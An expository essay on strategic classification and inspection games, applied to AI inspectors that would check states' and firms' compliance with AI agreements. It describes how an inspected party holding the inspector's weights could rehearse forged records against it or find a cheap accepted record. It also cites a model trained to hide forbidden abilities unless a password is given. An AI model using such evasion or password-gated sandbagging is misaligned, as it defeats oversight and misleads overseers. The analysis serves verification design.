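# Strategic classification and performative prediction as models of gaming a known inspector

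## Why an inspected party would know its inspector

Strategic classification is a field of machine learning theory about people or organisations that change the information a classifier uses about them in order to get a favourable decision. Typically, a loan applicant opens a second credit card only because the bank's scoring formula rewards it. Performative prediction, a related field, studies predictions that change the outcomes they forecast. When a warning of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another, the warning turns out wrong. Strategic classification took its present form in 2016 and performative prediction in 2020. The older theory of inspection games dates from the 1960s and studies how an inspector with limited means should check someone who may be cheating and who knows those limits.

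In the usual examples of strategic classification, one large institution judges many small parties. Proposals for international agreements on AI raise a different case, in which an AI model judges a state or a large firm.

An AI inspector is an AI model that examines a party's records or systems and tells the other side only whether that party broke an agreed rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes such inspections as part of a scheme of deterrence between states with rival AI projects. The forum post that introduced the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence), describes AIs that would inspect code and output "single-bit compliance signals". The rule might cap the computing power used to train any one model. To check compliance, the inspector could examine the plan for a training run, the full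 record of the run, the finished model and the logs of its use.

The inspected party can be a government or a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "Prover" for both, and adds that a government bound by an agreement could in turn constrain the companies on its territory. The literature calls the inspecting side the "Verifier".

An AI inspector would supply some of a person's judgement without retaining what it had read. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a computer's memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be wiped. They keep human assessors in reserve for disputes that no automated check can settle. At the extreme, those assessors might have to live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, which the report describes as unworkable in most scenarios.

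### Consent requires disclosure

A state that lets an inspector read its training code exposes some of its most valuable secrets and stakes its reputation on the verdict. It has to worry that the inspector will leak those secrets or accuse it falsely, and it can hardly rule out either without examining the inspector first.

The proposals mostly accept this. Harack and colleagues build their scheme on confidential computing, hardware techniques that let a program run on data its operator cannot see, and they consider it an advantage that both sides can review the code before it runs. They also assume the inspected party may refuse any check after seeing the code for it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, goes further and says all parties can inspect such code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose.

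That claim is fair for a short conventional program but much less convincing for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can work out from those numbers what rule the network uses to reach a verdict. A cautious party would therefore probably also ask for the training data, the training procedure, and a copy of the model to experiment on. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to test each other's models. The inspected party would then know the inspector because it had helped to build it. They write that the idea's viability depends on whether such systems can be competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

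Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the inspecting side may be unable to show that its check is reasonable without revealing all of the code, and that a party that has seen it all can prepare a submission that passes while defeating the purpose of the check. They expect "a kind of dance" in which each side proposes ways of proving compliance that protect its own secrets, and they do not claim to know where it would end.

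### Four conditions

A reader's comment under Hendrycks's post puts the inspector's difficulty in its bluntest form. The adversary, on this account, meets four conditions:

- It is a state.
- It has complete knowledge of how the inspector's makers trained it, and probably has the weights.
- It knows and controls the data that the inspector will read.
- If it passes, it never has to show that data to the other side.

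The commenter argues that an inspected state would know its inspector because it could not really agree to inspections unless it trusted the inspector to report accurately. The commenter then doubts that anyone could secure such an AI inspector before human-level general AI arrives. This doubt depends on the assumption that computers in general are too hard to secure, which the commenter attributes to the paper but personally disputes. None of these claims is based on an experiment. The conditions are not equally well supported, so they are worth considering separately.

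It looks hard for an inspector to avoid relying on data that the inspected party controls. A bank can ask an employer to confirm an applicant's salary, but a data centre's operator produces most of the logs of what its chips did. Satellite images and intelligence give outsiders some independent evidence, but Harack and colleagues judge such unilateral methods to be of limited use for learning what a state's computers are computing.

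An inspected party never has to reveal that a deception succeeded, so its inspector would have few real examples of deception to learn from. The makers of a spam filter find out about the spam they missed because users complain, but nobody complains when a doctored training record passes. A party that holds the inspector's weights can also test different versions of its records on its own copy and submit only one that has passed. The inspecting side would not see the failed drafts and, except by luck, would see no sign that the successful one was false.

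States have the money, engineers and time to study an inspector, and large AI firms have a good deal of each too. But a firm may lack the power to refuse an inspection. A regulator can impose one by law, using a model the firm has never examined, so the argument from consent is weaker for firms than for states.

### What the inspecting side could keep secret

The condition most open to challenge is that the inspected party knows its inspector. Harack and colleagues recommend combining open infrastructure with secret test content, since a party that knows the tests can "teach to the test". They also advise major states to hold private evaluations and never reveal them to anyone.

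In a recent pilot, a firm accepted tests it could not see. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The evaluation took place in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory. Google did not see the prompts and the evaluators did not see the weights. Each side uploaded its code and its secrets, and the code ran only after both sides had approved it. Either side could hide parts of its code if those parts called only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the result to an exam whose questions the student has had no chance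 to see.

This is real progress over the demonstration that Harack cites as ready to apply at scale, in which the nonprofit OpenMined worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to Trask and colleagues, that trial ran GPT-2, a small, long-superseded language model, on a sample of five rows.

In principle, an inspecting side could load a secret AI inspector into such an enclave instead of secret prompts, but a state would probably not agree to this. The list of permitted functions prevents the hidden code from sending data out, but the verdict still leaves the enclave, and a hidden inspector could use it to answer a question nobody had agreed to. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, where one bit is enough to reveal a weakness. They offer partial remedies, such as neutral third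 parties with greater access to the secret material, and leave a robust solution to later work.

The evaluators would also have to keep the secret from a state that wanted it. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In the pilot, Google supplied the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators' secrecy depended heavily on the chipmakers. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may have flaws that a well-resourced adversary could use to steal evaluation data. Harack is optimistic about the technology for commercial models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

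The most plausible starting assumption is that the inspected party knows what kind of model will inspect it and how its makers trained it, and has the model's weights or something close to them. The party may not know which records the inspector will open or exactly what the inspecting side will ask. For a firm under domestic regulation, one should assume somewhat less knowledge.

### The vocabulary of gamed classifiers

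A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "compliant" and "violation", based on features, which are measurable facts about each case. For example, Scher and Thiergart discuss a classifier that would recognise what a data centre is doing from its power draw, its network traffic and the numerical precision of its calculations. An AI inspector that returns a one-bit verdict is also a classifier, but with far richer features.

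An inspector can err by flagging a party that complied (a false alarm) or by passing one that did not (a missed violation). The detection rate is the probability that the inspector flags a real violation it examines, so at a rate of 90 per cent it misses one examined violation in ten. A reader of *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute*, a draft design for verification between rival states, suspects that AI inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating party could persuade the other side to disregard the true ones.

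Gaming means changing the features to get a better verdict without changing the conduct being judged. Harack and colleagues describe a party that trains a forbidden model to perform poorly unless the user's query contains a password. External tests then show only modest abilities, although the model still has the forbidden ones. Improvement means changing the features by changing the conduct, which for an inspected party means complying. A classifier given only the features may be unable to distinguish gaming from improvement.

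Both have a cost. A cost function, usually written *c*(*x*, *x′*), gives the cost to a party of moving from the features it has, *x*, to the features it shows, *x′*. One such feature is how heavily the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart guess that an operator could disguise training on this feature by making it less efficient, at perhaps 20 per cent extra cost, and they think the relevant actors could afford that. A party's best response to a rule is the action that gives it the highest payoff under that rule, counting both the value of a better verdict and the cost of getting one.

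The inspecting side's best strategy depends on who moves first. Under commitment, which economists also call Stackelberg leadership, it announces a rule and keeps to it, so it can choose the rule with the other side's response in mind. (In cryptography, "commitment" instead means a digital seal that fixes a piece of data without revealing it.) An AI inspector with weights that both parties have examined and frozen comes close to a literal commitment until someone retrains it. Where neither side can commit, theorists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone.

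### A running example

Suppose an inspector scores every AI data centre operator's compliance from 0 to 10, based on the operator's records. The inspector announces a threshold *t*. Records that score *t* or more pass, and the rest fail.

Each operator has an honest score *x*, the score its records would show if it did not alter them. Only operators with an honest score above 5 comply with the agreement. An operator can doctor its records to show a higher score *x′*. Passing adds 2 to its payoff and each point of faked score subtracts 1, so its payoff is 2 − (*x′* − *x*) if *x′* is at least *t*, and −(*x′* − *x*) otherwise. The honest score is fixed, so an operator in this version can fake a higher score but cannot improve its actual compliance.

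The inspecting side wants as few errors as possible. It misses a violation when it passes an operator with an honest score of 5 or less, and it raises a false alarm when it fails one with an honest score above 5. If nobody doctored records, a threshold of 5 would lead to errors only for operators at exactly 5. But the operators know the threshold and what passing is worth to them.

The example assumes that all operators value a pass equally and pay the same price per faked point, that the inspecting side knows both numbers, and that each operator accepts the threshold as given. These simplifications are tolerable for a bank with a hundred thousand loan applicants, but a state may value a pass at far more than its forgeries cost, can conceal both figures, and helps negotiate the threshold. Which theorems about gamed classifiers still hold when the classified party is a state or a large firm?

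## Inspection games and the first classifiers built for an opponent, 1962 to 2011

The theory of inspection games began with arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious attempts at such a theory to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND memorandum, considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items. These might be products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or tremors under a nuclear test ban, each of which could be an earthquake or a bomb.

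Such an inspector cannot use the statistics of quality control unchanged, because factory defects occur at random, while a violator picks the time and place where it expects nobody to look. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, count a problem as an inspection game only if the adversary acts strategically. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, a chapter of the 2002 *Handbook of Game Theory*, and its applications by then included insurance audits and environmental surveillance.

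### Why neither side can settle on one action

In this example, the inspecting side can inspect a site or stay away, and the inspected party can comply or violate. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the inspecting side's first in each cell.

| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
| Stay away | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

For now, an inspection always catches a violation. The inspecting side loses 1 for each inspection and 10 for each undetected violation. When it catches a violation, it still loses 5 because the agreement has failed, plus the 1 for the inspection. The idea that both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation goes back to Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966). With this preference, one side's loss is no longer always the other's gain, as it was in Dresher's version.

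No pair of fixed actions is stable in this game. If the inspector always inspects, the party complies, so the inspections waste money and the inspector would rather stop. If the inspector stops, the party violates, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

Both sides therefore have to randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities make the other's two actions equally good on average. Let *q* be the probability of an inspection. The party averages −9*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 10*q* if it violates and 0 if it complies, so it is indifferent at *q* = 0.1. Let *v* be the probability of a violation. The inspecting side averages −(1 − *v*) − 6*v* = −1 − 5*v* if it inspects and −10*v* if it stays away, which are equal at *v* = 0.2. So the party breaks the agreement one time in five, and the inspecting side's average payoff is −2. The party averages 0, the same as if it always complied.

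In this solution, heavier penalties do not reduce violations. If the party's loss rose from 9 to 99, the inspection rate would fall to 0.01, but the violation rate *v* would stay at 0.2 because it depends only on the inspecting side's payoffs.

Avenhaus applied a similar game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger either pays a fare *f* or rides free and risks a fine *b*, and each check costs *e*. The model assumes that passengers know how often inspectors check but cannot tell when a check is coming. In equilibrium the inspectors check a fraction *f*/*b* of passengers, a fraction *e*/*b* ride without a ticket, and the fines exactly cover the cost of checking. The actual rate of checks was close to *f*/*b*, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that the checks were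 not purely random, and habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

### What an inspector gains by announcing its rate

Maschler changed the order of play by letting the inspector announce its inspection probabilities before the other side acts. The inspected party has promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word in reply.

Suppose the inspecting side in the table announces that it will inspect with probability 0.11, and does so. Violating now earns the party 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 on average, so it always complies. The inspecting side loses 1 on each of about eleven inspections per hundred periods and suffers no violations, so its average payoff is −0.11 instead of −2. It inspects at nearly the same rate as before, so nearly all of the gain comes from the change in the party's behaviour.

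The party violated in the earlier game because the inspector could not commit to inspecting. If the inspector had been sure of compliance, it would have stopped inspecting to save the cost, and the party knew that. Inspections were worthwhile only because the party occasionally violated. A binding announcement keeps the inspections going without any violations.

The inspector therefore benefits from being known. A rate of 0.11 does not deter a party that doesn't know it and guesses 0.05, so the inspector has good reason to publish its rate and prove that it keeps to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, call this the "inspector-leadership principle". In their model, the inspector tells the inspected party about its safeguards procedures, and under reasonable assumptions the party then complies.

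The outcome of each random draw still has to stay secret until the party has acted. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the models of Dresher and Maschler, and describes the inspector's random device as a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify. A party that could predict the wheel would violate whenever it was going to land on "stay away". An AI inspector could similarly publish how often it opens a given kind of record while choosing the individual records at random. Maschler's result supports publishing those rates, but not releasing the inspector's weights, which reveal how it recognises a violation once it looks.

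The result also requires the inspector to keep inspecting at the same rate once everybody complies, even though inspecting less would save money. At a rate of exactly 0.1, the party is indifferent between complying and violating, and Maschler assumed that it would then choose whichever the inspector prefers. This assumption matters little, since a slightly higher rate makes compliance strictly better.

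A more worrying assumption is that the inspecting side knows the party's payoffs. If it announces a rate of 0.11 to a party that would actually gain 2 from an undetected violation, violating earns the party 2 − 11 × 0.11 = 0.79. The party then violates every time, and the inspecting side's average payoff drops to −9.56, far worse than the −2 it would get without an announcement if both sides knew the payoffs in the table. An inspector that means to lead should therefore announce a rate well above its best estimate of the minimum.

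### Running out of inspections

In Dresher's model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits, and the inspected party knows how many remain. Suppose there are two months and one inspection, and the party can violate once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 9 if it is caught. Let *p* be the probability that the inspector comes in the first month. If the party waits, it can violate safely in the second month if the inspection has been used, and must comply otherwise, so its expected gain from waiting is *p*. Its expected gain from violating at once is −9*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/11, so the inspector should save its visit for the second month with probability 10/11.

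When the inspector commits to this schedule, the party complies as long as an inspection remains. *Recursive Inspection Games* proves this for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. But once the inspections run out, the party violates as often as it likes. In the two-month example, this happens with probability 1/11 even when the inspector follows the schedule. An agreement that fixes the number of inspections per year has this weakness. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device.

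Von Stengel also analyzes the case where the inspecting side does not find out about successful violations. He shows that its best schedule does not depend on how many violations the inspected party has already got away with, provided that the penalty for each violation is in fixed proportion to the gain at stake. This result covers only violations in periods when nobody inspected, because in his model an inspector who is present never misses one.

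### The deterrence condition

Real inspections do miss things. Let *G* be the party's gain from an undetected violation, *L* its loss if the inspector catches it, *q* the probability of an inspection, and *s* the detection rate. The inspector catches a violation with probability *qs*, so violating earns the party (1 − *qs*)*G* − *qsL* on average, while complying earns it 0. Violating does not pay if *qs*(*G* + *L*) is at least *G*, or

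*q* × *s* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. An inspector with a detection rate of 0.5 must therefore inspect with probability at least 0.2, twice the rate a perfect inspector would need. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state under an arms-control treaty in the special case where the inspectors always come (*q* = 1). *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for audits attached to a learned classifier.

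Only the ratio of *G* to *L* matters. If the party would gain as much from a violation as it would lose if caught, the right-hand side would be 0.5 and the same inspector would have to come every time. If *G* were greater than *L*, no inspection rate would be enough. This is a serious limit for agreements on AI, because a government might expect a very large advantage from a forbidden project, and other states may struggle to impose an equally large loss.

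False alarms raise the required inspection rate because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose one in ten inspections of a complying party ends in a false accusation that lowers its payoff by 5. Complying then has an expected payoff of −0.5*q* instead of 0, and the minimum inspection rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.22. Avenhaus also considers an inspector that always inspects but can choose how sensitive its test is. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms. If the inspector can credibly announce its choice, its best option is the lowest false-alarm rate at which violating is no longer better than complying, and the party then complies.

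In that last model, only the inspecting side varies *s*. The inspected party can decide whether and when to violate, but it cannot alter the chance that an inspector who looks will recognise the violation. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger, Akira Okada classes detection probabilities as "technical parameters", in contrast to the "political parameters" that describe what each side wants. That classification is fair for a good seal on a container, but doubtful for an AI inspector if the party can rehearse against a copy of it. Any fall in *s* would call for a higher *q*. The summary of Dresher's 1962 memorandum already warns that a party might tamper with the items before the inspector samples them, to make detection less likely.

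### Classifiers that expect a disguise

Computer scientists later built models in which the opponent does control how its conduct looks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set up a game between a learned classifier and an adversary that alters the features the classifier uses. They tested it on spam, but little in the model is specific to email. The adversary's conduct is fixed and it chooses only the disguise, since a spammer will send spam whatever the filter does.

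Their classifier is naive Bayes, which adds up a number for each feature, positive if the feature is more common in malicious cases and negative if it is more common in innocent ones. It labels a case malicious if the total is above a threshold. Each feature the adversary changes has a cost. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than it gains by passing.

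For each message it receives, the improved classifier adds up the probabilities of all the malicious messages that the adversary would have turned into that exact message. This raises the estimated probability that a message with just enough reassuring words to pass is malicious.

One of their data sets contained 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary classifier caught about 80 per cent of the unaltered spam, missing 94 messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to a message, the ordinary classifier missed all 481, while the improved one missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the improved classifier missed 164 and the ordinary one missed 408.

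The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the classifier moving last. The adversary had prepared its disguises against the ordinary classifier, assuming that the classifier did not account for an adversary. The improved classifier was then built with knowledge of the adversary's costs, gains and method. An inspected party that has the inspector's weights would move last instead.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns over many rounds, with the adversary adding words and treating each new classifier as naive Bayes. The game never settled, and the classifier's performance swung between two levels. Words that the adversary added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so it dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the adversary went back to using them.

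The model assumes that each side has complete information about the other. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Their objection is sound for spam, but a state that has examined an AI inspector before consenting to it comes much closer to knowing what the model assumes the adversary knows. The assumption that the classifier has complete information about the adversary is harder to defend, since no state would publish what its forgeries cost.

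In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the learner move first by committing to a model, which the opponent sees before altering the data. They preferred this to existing approaches for two reasons. Planning for an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible is too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants money and doesn't care about causing errors for their own sake. Planning for a simultaneous equilibrium is safe only if the equilibrium is unique, the opponent plays its part in it, and the opponent learns nothing about the model in advance. The last condition fails if the opponent can probe the model.

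The learner must choose the model that will have the lowest loss once the opponent has altered the data. The opponent minimises its own loss plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance it moves the features. The learner's optimisation problem therefore contains the opponent's, and problems of this type are NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly) even when all the formulas are linear.

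Brückner and Scheffer found a more manageable case, in which the classifier scores each item by a weighted sum of its features, the opponent's loss is smooth and convex, and the features can take any value. The opponent then moves each item from *x* to *x* + *τw*, where *w* is the list of the classifier's weights and the number *τ* sets how far the item moves. Movement in any other direction would incur a penalty without improving the score. Because the learner can write the response in this form, the nested problems reduce to one. Standard software can then find a local optimum, though not necessarily the best solution overall.

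Like Maschler's inspector, the learner does at least as well by moving first as in a simultaneous equilibrium, provided that the opponent has a single best response, because the learner could always announce the model it would have used in that equilibrium. The inspector keeps its random draw secret, and the other party responds by complying. The learner, however, reveals its whole rule to an opponent who cannot change an item's class and so can respond only by disguising the item better. The learner would do better still if the opponent knew nothing about the model and left the data alone.

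Honest parties have almost no role in either classifier model. Dalvi and colleagues assume that innocent senders never change their messages, and Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, legitimate and abusive, as one player. A complying state might well adjust its records too if it feared a false accusation, but neither model describes that choice.

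## Strategic classification, 2016

Honest parties can also respond to a rule they know. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) gave every party the same choice between showing its true features and paying to change them, whether or not it deserved a good verdict. They presented the paper at a conference in 2016, and most later work in the field starts from their model. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own. The number of books predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody will read.

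"Strategic Classification" studies classifiers whose rules are public. Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy was a fragile defence because information about a classifier leaks and outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. They hoped to design public classifiers that were about as accurate as secret ones, but acknowledged that the analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

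### Jury and Contestant

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. There is a population of parties, each with features *x*, and a true rule *h* that gives 1 to the parties that deserve to pass and −1 to the rest. Changing features from *x* to *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*). The game has two moves:

1. Jury, who knows the population, the true rule and the cost function, publishes a classifier *f*, which gives 1 (pass) or −1 (fail) to every possible set of features.
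2. Contestant, who knows all of this and has seen *f*, decides for each party which features Δ(*x*) to show.

Contestant's payoff for a party is the verdict minus the cost, *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). A pass is worth 2 more than a fail. Contestant therefore changes a party's features only if the true ones would fail and some passing set has a cost of less than 2. It then picks the passing set with the lowest cost.

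Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*). Its verdict is based on the features shown but must be correct for the original ones, which Jury does not see. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, point out that gaming works only because the original features are private, since a judge who knew them could ignore any change. The strategic maximum is the highest payoff Jury can get when Contestant responds in its own interest.

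The running example is a game of this kind, with a gain of 2 from passing and a cost of 1 per faked point. If Jury sets the threshold at 5, the boundary of compliance, an operator with an honest score of 3.5 fakes the missing 1.5 points and passes, because the cost of 1.5 is less than the gain of 2. Every operator with an honest score between 3 and 5 does the same. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a fifth of all operators are violators who pass.

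A threshold of 7 removes these errors. For an operator at exactly 5, reaching the threshold would cost 2 and gain 2, so it doesn't move and fails. An operator at 5.1 can reach it at a cost of 1.9, so it does and passes. The rule passes exactly the operators above 5, but those between 5 and 7 have to doctor their records even though they comply. Later papers examined this burden.

The higher threshold works because every operator can raise its score by the same two points. Gaming shifts the scores but never moves a violator above an operator that complies.

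### Why a threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that a threshold is the best possible rule for a whole class of costs. They call a cost function separable if one can write it as

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

Here *c*₂(*y*) is the cost of showing the features *y*, and *c*₁(*x*) is the part of that cost that the party's true features *x* already cover. In the school example, a family that has 50 books and wants to show 100 pays for 50 more. The model also requires every value of *c*₁ to be a value of *c*₂, which ensures that each party has an option with zero cost. In the running example, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both the score.

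The proof takes any classifier *f*, however complicated, and replaces it with a threshold that does equally well:

1. A party with true features *x* passes if some accepted features *y* cost it less than 2. For a separable cost, this means that *c*₂(*y*) is less than *c*₁(*x*) + 2.
2. The party only needs the cheapest accepted features. Let *s* be the lowest value of *c*₂ among all the features that *f* accepts. The parties that pass are then exactly those with *c*₁(*x*) > *s* − 2.
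3. Two classifiers with the same *s* therefore pass the same parties, even if they disagree about almost every other set of features.
4. The rule "accept *y* if *c*₂(*y*) is at least *s*" has the same *s* as *f*, so Jury can use it instead and lose nothing.

Jury's search through all possible classifiers has become a search for one number.

The second step implies that if forging costs are separable and the inspected party knows the inspector, only the lowest-cost record the inspector accepts affects who passes. Suppose an AI inspector, a neural network, correctly requires records worth 7 points, except that it also accepts one strangely formatted record that costs no more to produce than an honest record worth 2. Every operator above 0 can meet that cost, so they all pass. High accuracy on ordinary records would not prevent this, and a party with a copy of the weights can search for such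 a record for as long as it likes.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

In practice Jury does not know the true rule for every party. In a second version of the game, it knows the cost function and has *m* labelled examples, each consisting of a party's original features and the correct verdict. For each example, the algorithm computes *c*₁(*x*) and then the highest threshold, up to *c*₁(*x*) + 2, that the party could reach. It needs to try only these thresholds and one so high that everybody fails, because the number of errors on the sample changes nowhere else. It counts the errors each threshold would cause after gaming and keeps the one with the fewest.

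If the lowest-scoring compliant operator in the sample has an honest score of 5.4, the algorithm sets the threshold at 7.4 and wrongly fails the few operators with honest scores between 5 and 5.4, who were not in the sample.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the classifier's accuracy is within *ε* of the strategic maximum, provided that

2√(ln(*m* + 1)/*m*) + √(ln(2/*δ*)/(8*m*)) ≤ *ε*/8.

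This bound requires about 400,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the maximum. Bounds of this type are usually very loose, and finding one threshold should take far fewer examples. But an inspecting side might have only a few dozen records from rival states, and it could rarely be sure that they were undoctored or that their labels were right.

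Hardt and colleagues also proved a stronger version in which one set of features works for many true rules at once, though this adds a term that measures how varied those rules are. To their surprise, the algorithm stays fast even when the true rule is computationally hard to learn. Because of gaming, Jury can do no better than a threshold, however complicated the true rule is.

A classifier near the strategic maximum can still be inaccurate. If parties can freely fake the feature that separates compliance from violation, Jury can't tell them apart and can do no better than give everyone the same verdict. The theorem then guarantees accuracy close to that of this uniform verdict.

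### When the costs have no simple structure

Forgery is often easy only from certain starting points. A party that ran a forbidden training job might easily relabel it as a permitted job of the same size but find it very hard to pass it off as anything else. There may be no pair of functions *c*₁ and *c*₂ that fits this pattern.

Hardt and colleagues extended the method to costs that are the minimum of *k* separable functions. One can think of these functions as *k* methods of forgery, of which the party uses the one with the lowest cost. Jury sets one threshold per method and accepts only features that meet them all. Any cost function on a finite population has this form, but *k* may be enormous, and the running time grows like *m* to the power *k*.

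"Strategic Classification" proves that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for general costs. This remains true if the costs form a metric, meaning that moving from *x* to *y* costs as much as moving back, and a detour never costs less than the direct move. It also remains true if Jury knows the correct label of every member of the population.

The proof reduces 3SAT, a known hard problem, to a classification problem. A 3SAT formula contains *m* clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether one can choose a literal from every clause without choosing both a variable and its negation.

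In the population built from the formula, every move has a cost of either 1.5 or 2.5, and Contestant will make only the moves that cost 1.5. For every pair of clauses there is a group of deserving parties. Jury cannot accept their original features, because a huge group of undeserving parties could copy them at the lower cost. The deserving group can get in only by moving to a set of features that stands for two compatible literals, one from each clause. If Jury accepts that set, it also admits two groups of undeserving parties, one for each literal.

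The groups are sized so that Jury benefits only if the doors for all the pairs of clauses share the same *m* literals, one per clause. Jury then gains *Km*(*m* − 1) correct verdicts and loses *K*(*m*(*m* − 1) − 1), where *K* is a large number that sets the scale. The net gain is *K*, less a small amount for the doors. If the doors use even one more literal, Jury loses more than it gains. A fast method for finding a nearly optimal classifier could therefore be used to determine whether the formula has a solution.

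*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with metric costs, it is hard for the Jury to find even a local optimum, a classifier that it cannot improve by changing the verdict on any single set of features. A fast general method for finding one would also solve a large family of local search problems that have no known fast method. For linear classifiers, which weigh and add up features, *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that fitting the best one to a sample is tractable if all parties face the same costs and, roughly, the undeserving value a pass at least as much as the deserving. The problem is NP-hard in general when costs differ between parties, as they would between states.

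These are worst-case results about contrived populations. The 2016 theorem concerns errors that shrink as the population grows, so it does not rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the best. For an AI inspector, not knowing the costs seems a more pressing problem than the time needed to compute with them.

### The Apontador experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post short tips about places. The data set has 7,076 tips, half of them spam. They used the 15 of its 60 features that best distinguish spam from genuine tips, such as the number of web links and the number of followers the user has.

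"Strategic Classification" sets the spammer's costs by hand and calls the exact values rather arbitrary. The costs are mostly lost revenue, since a spammer can easily delete a link but then has nothing to advertise. Seven features, including links, phone numbers and the rating of the place, were costly to decrease. Four, including the number of followers, were costly to increase, and four more, such as the number of words, cost a tenth as much to increase.

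The authors compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two classes by a weighted sum of the features and ignores gaming. The SVM would have done very badly if the assumed costs had been exactly right, so the authors deliberately introduced errors into the costs their algorithm assumed. They added random noise to the cost weights it received and gave the simulated spammers a true cost that included a squared-distance term, which no separable function can represent. They also varied how far the spammers were willing to move.

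The strategic classification algorithm beat the SVM even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed cost function often beat both.

"Strategic Classification" used real tips but simulated the gaming, calculating how each tip would change from the same kind of formula that its algorithm assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates moderate errors within its own model of behaviour. It did not test whether spammers behave that way. The SVM was also a weak baseline, because it was the only method in the comparison that did not account for gaming.

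*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reported less favourable results for the 2016 algorithm on the same data, with the same kind of mixed cost. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81 per cent accurate when nobody gamed and about 54 per cent accurate when people did, barely better than guessing. The 2016 algorithm reached about 69 per cent when the true cost was almost exactly linear, as it assumed, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50 per cent as the squared-distance part grew. The 2021 paper's own method, which trains the classifier on simulated responses, reached about 80 per cent, but it was given the true cost function.

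### What if Jury has the costs wrong?

A university can find out roughly what tutoring costs its applicants, but an inspector might have little more than guesses, such as Scher and Thiergart's figure of 20 per cent for disguising a training run.

Jury most needs to know the party's reach, which is the number of points the party is willing to fake. Reach equals the gain from a pass divided by the price per point. The table shows the results for the running example if Jury assumes a gain of 2 and sets the threshold at 7, with honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 10.

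| Actual gain from a pass | Operators that pass at 7 | Wrong verdicts | Threshold without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 5 | none | 7 |
| 4 | above 3 | 20% | 9 |
| 6 | above 1 | 40% | 11, off the scale |
| 8 | all | 50% | 13, off the scale |

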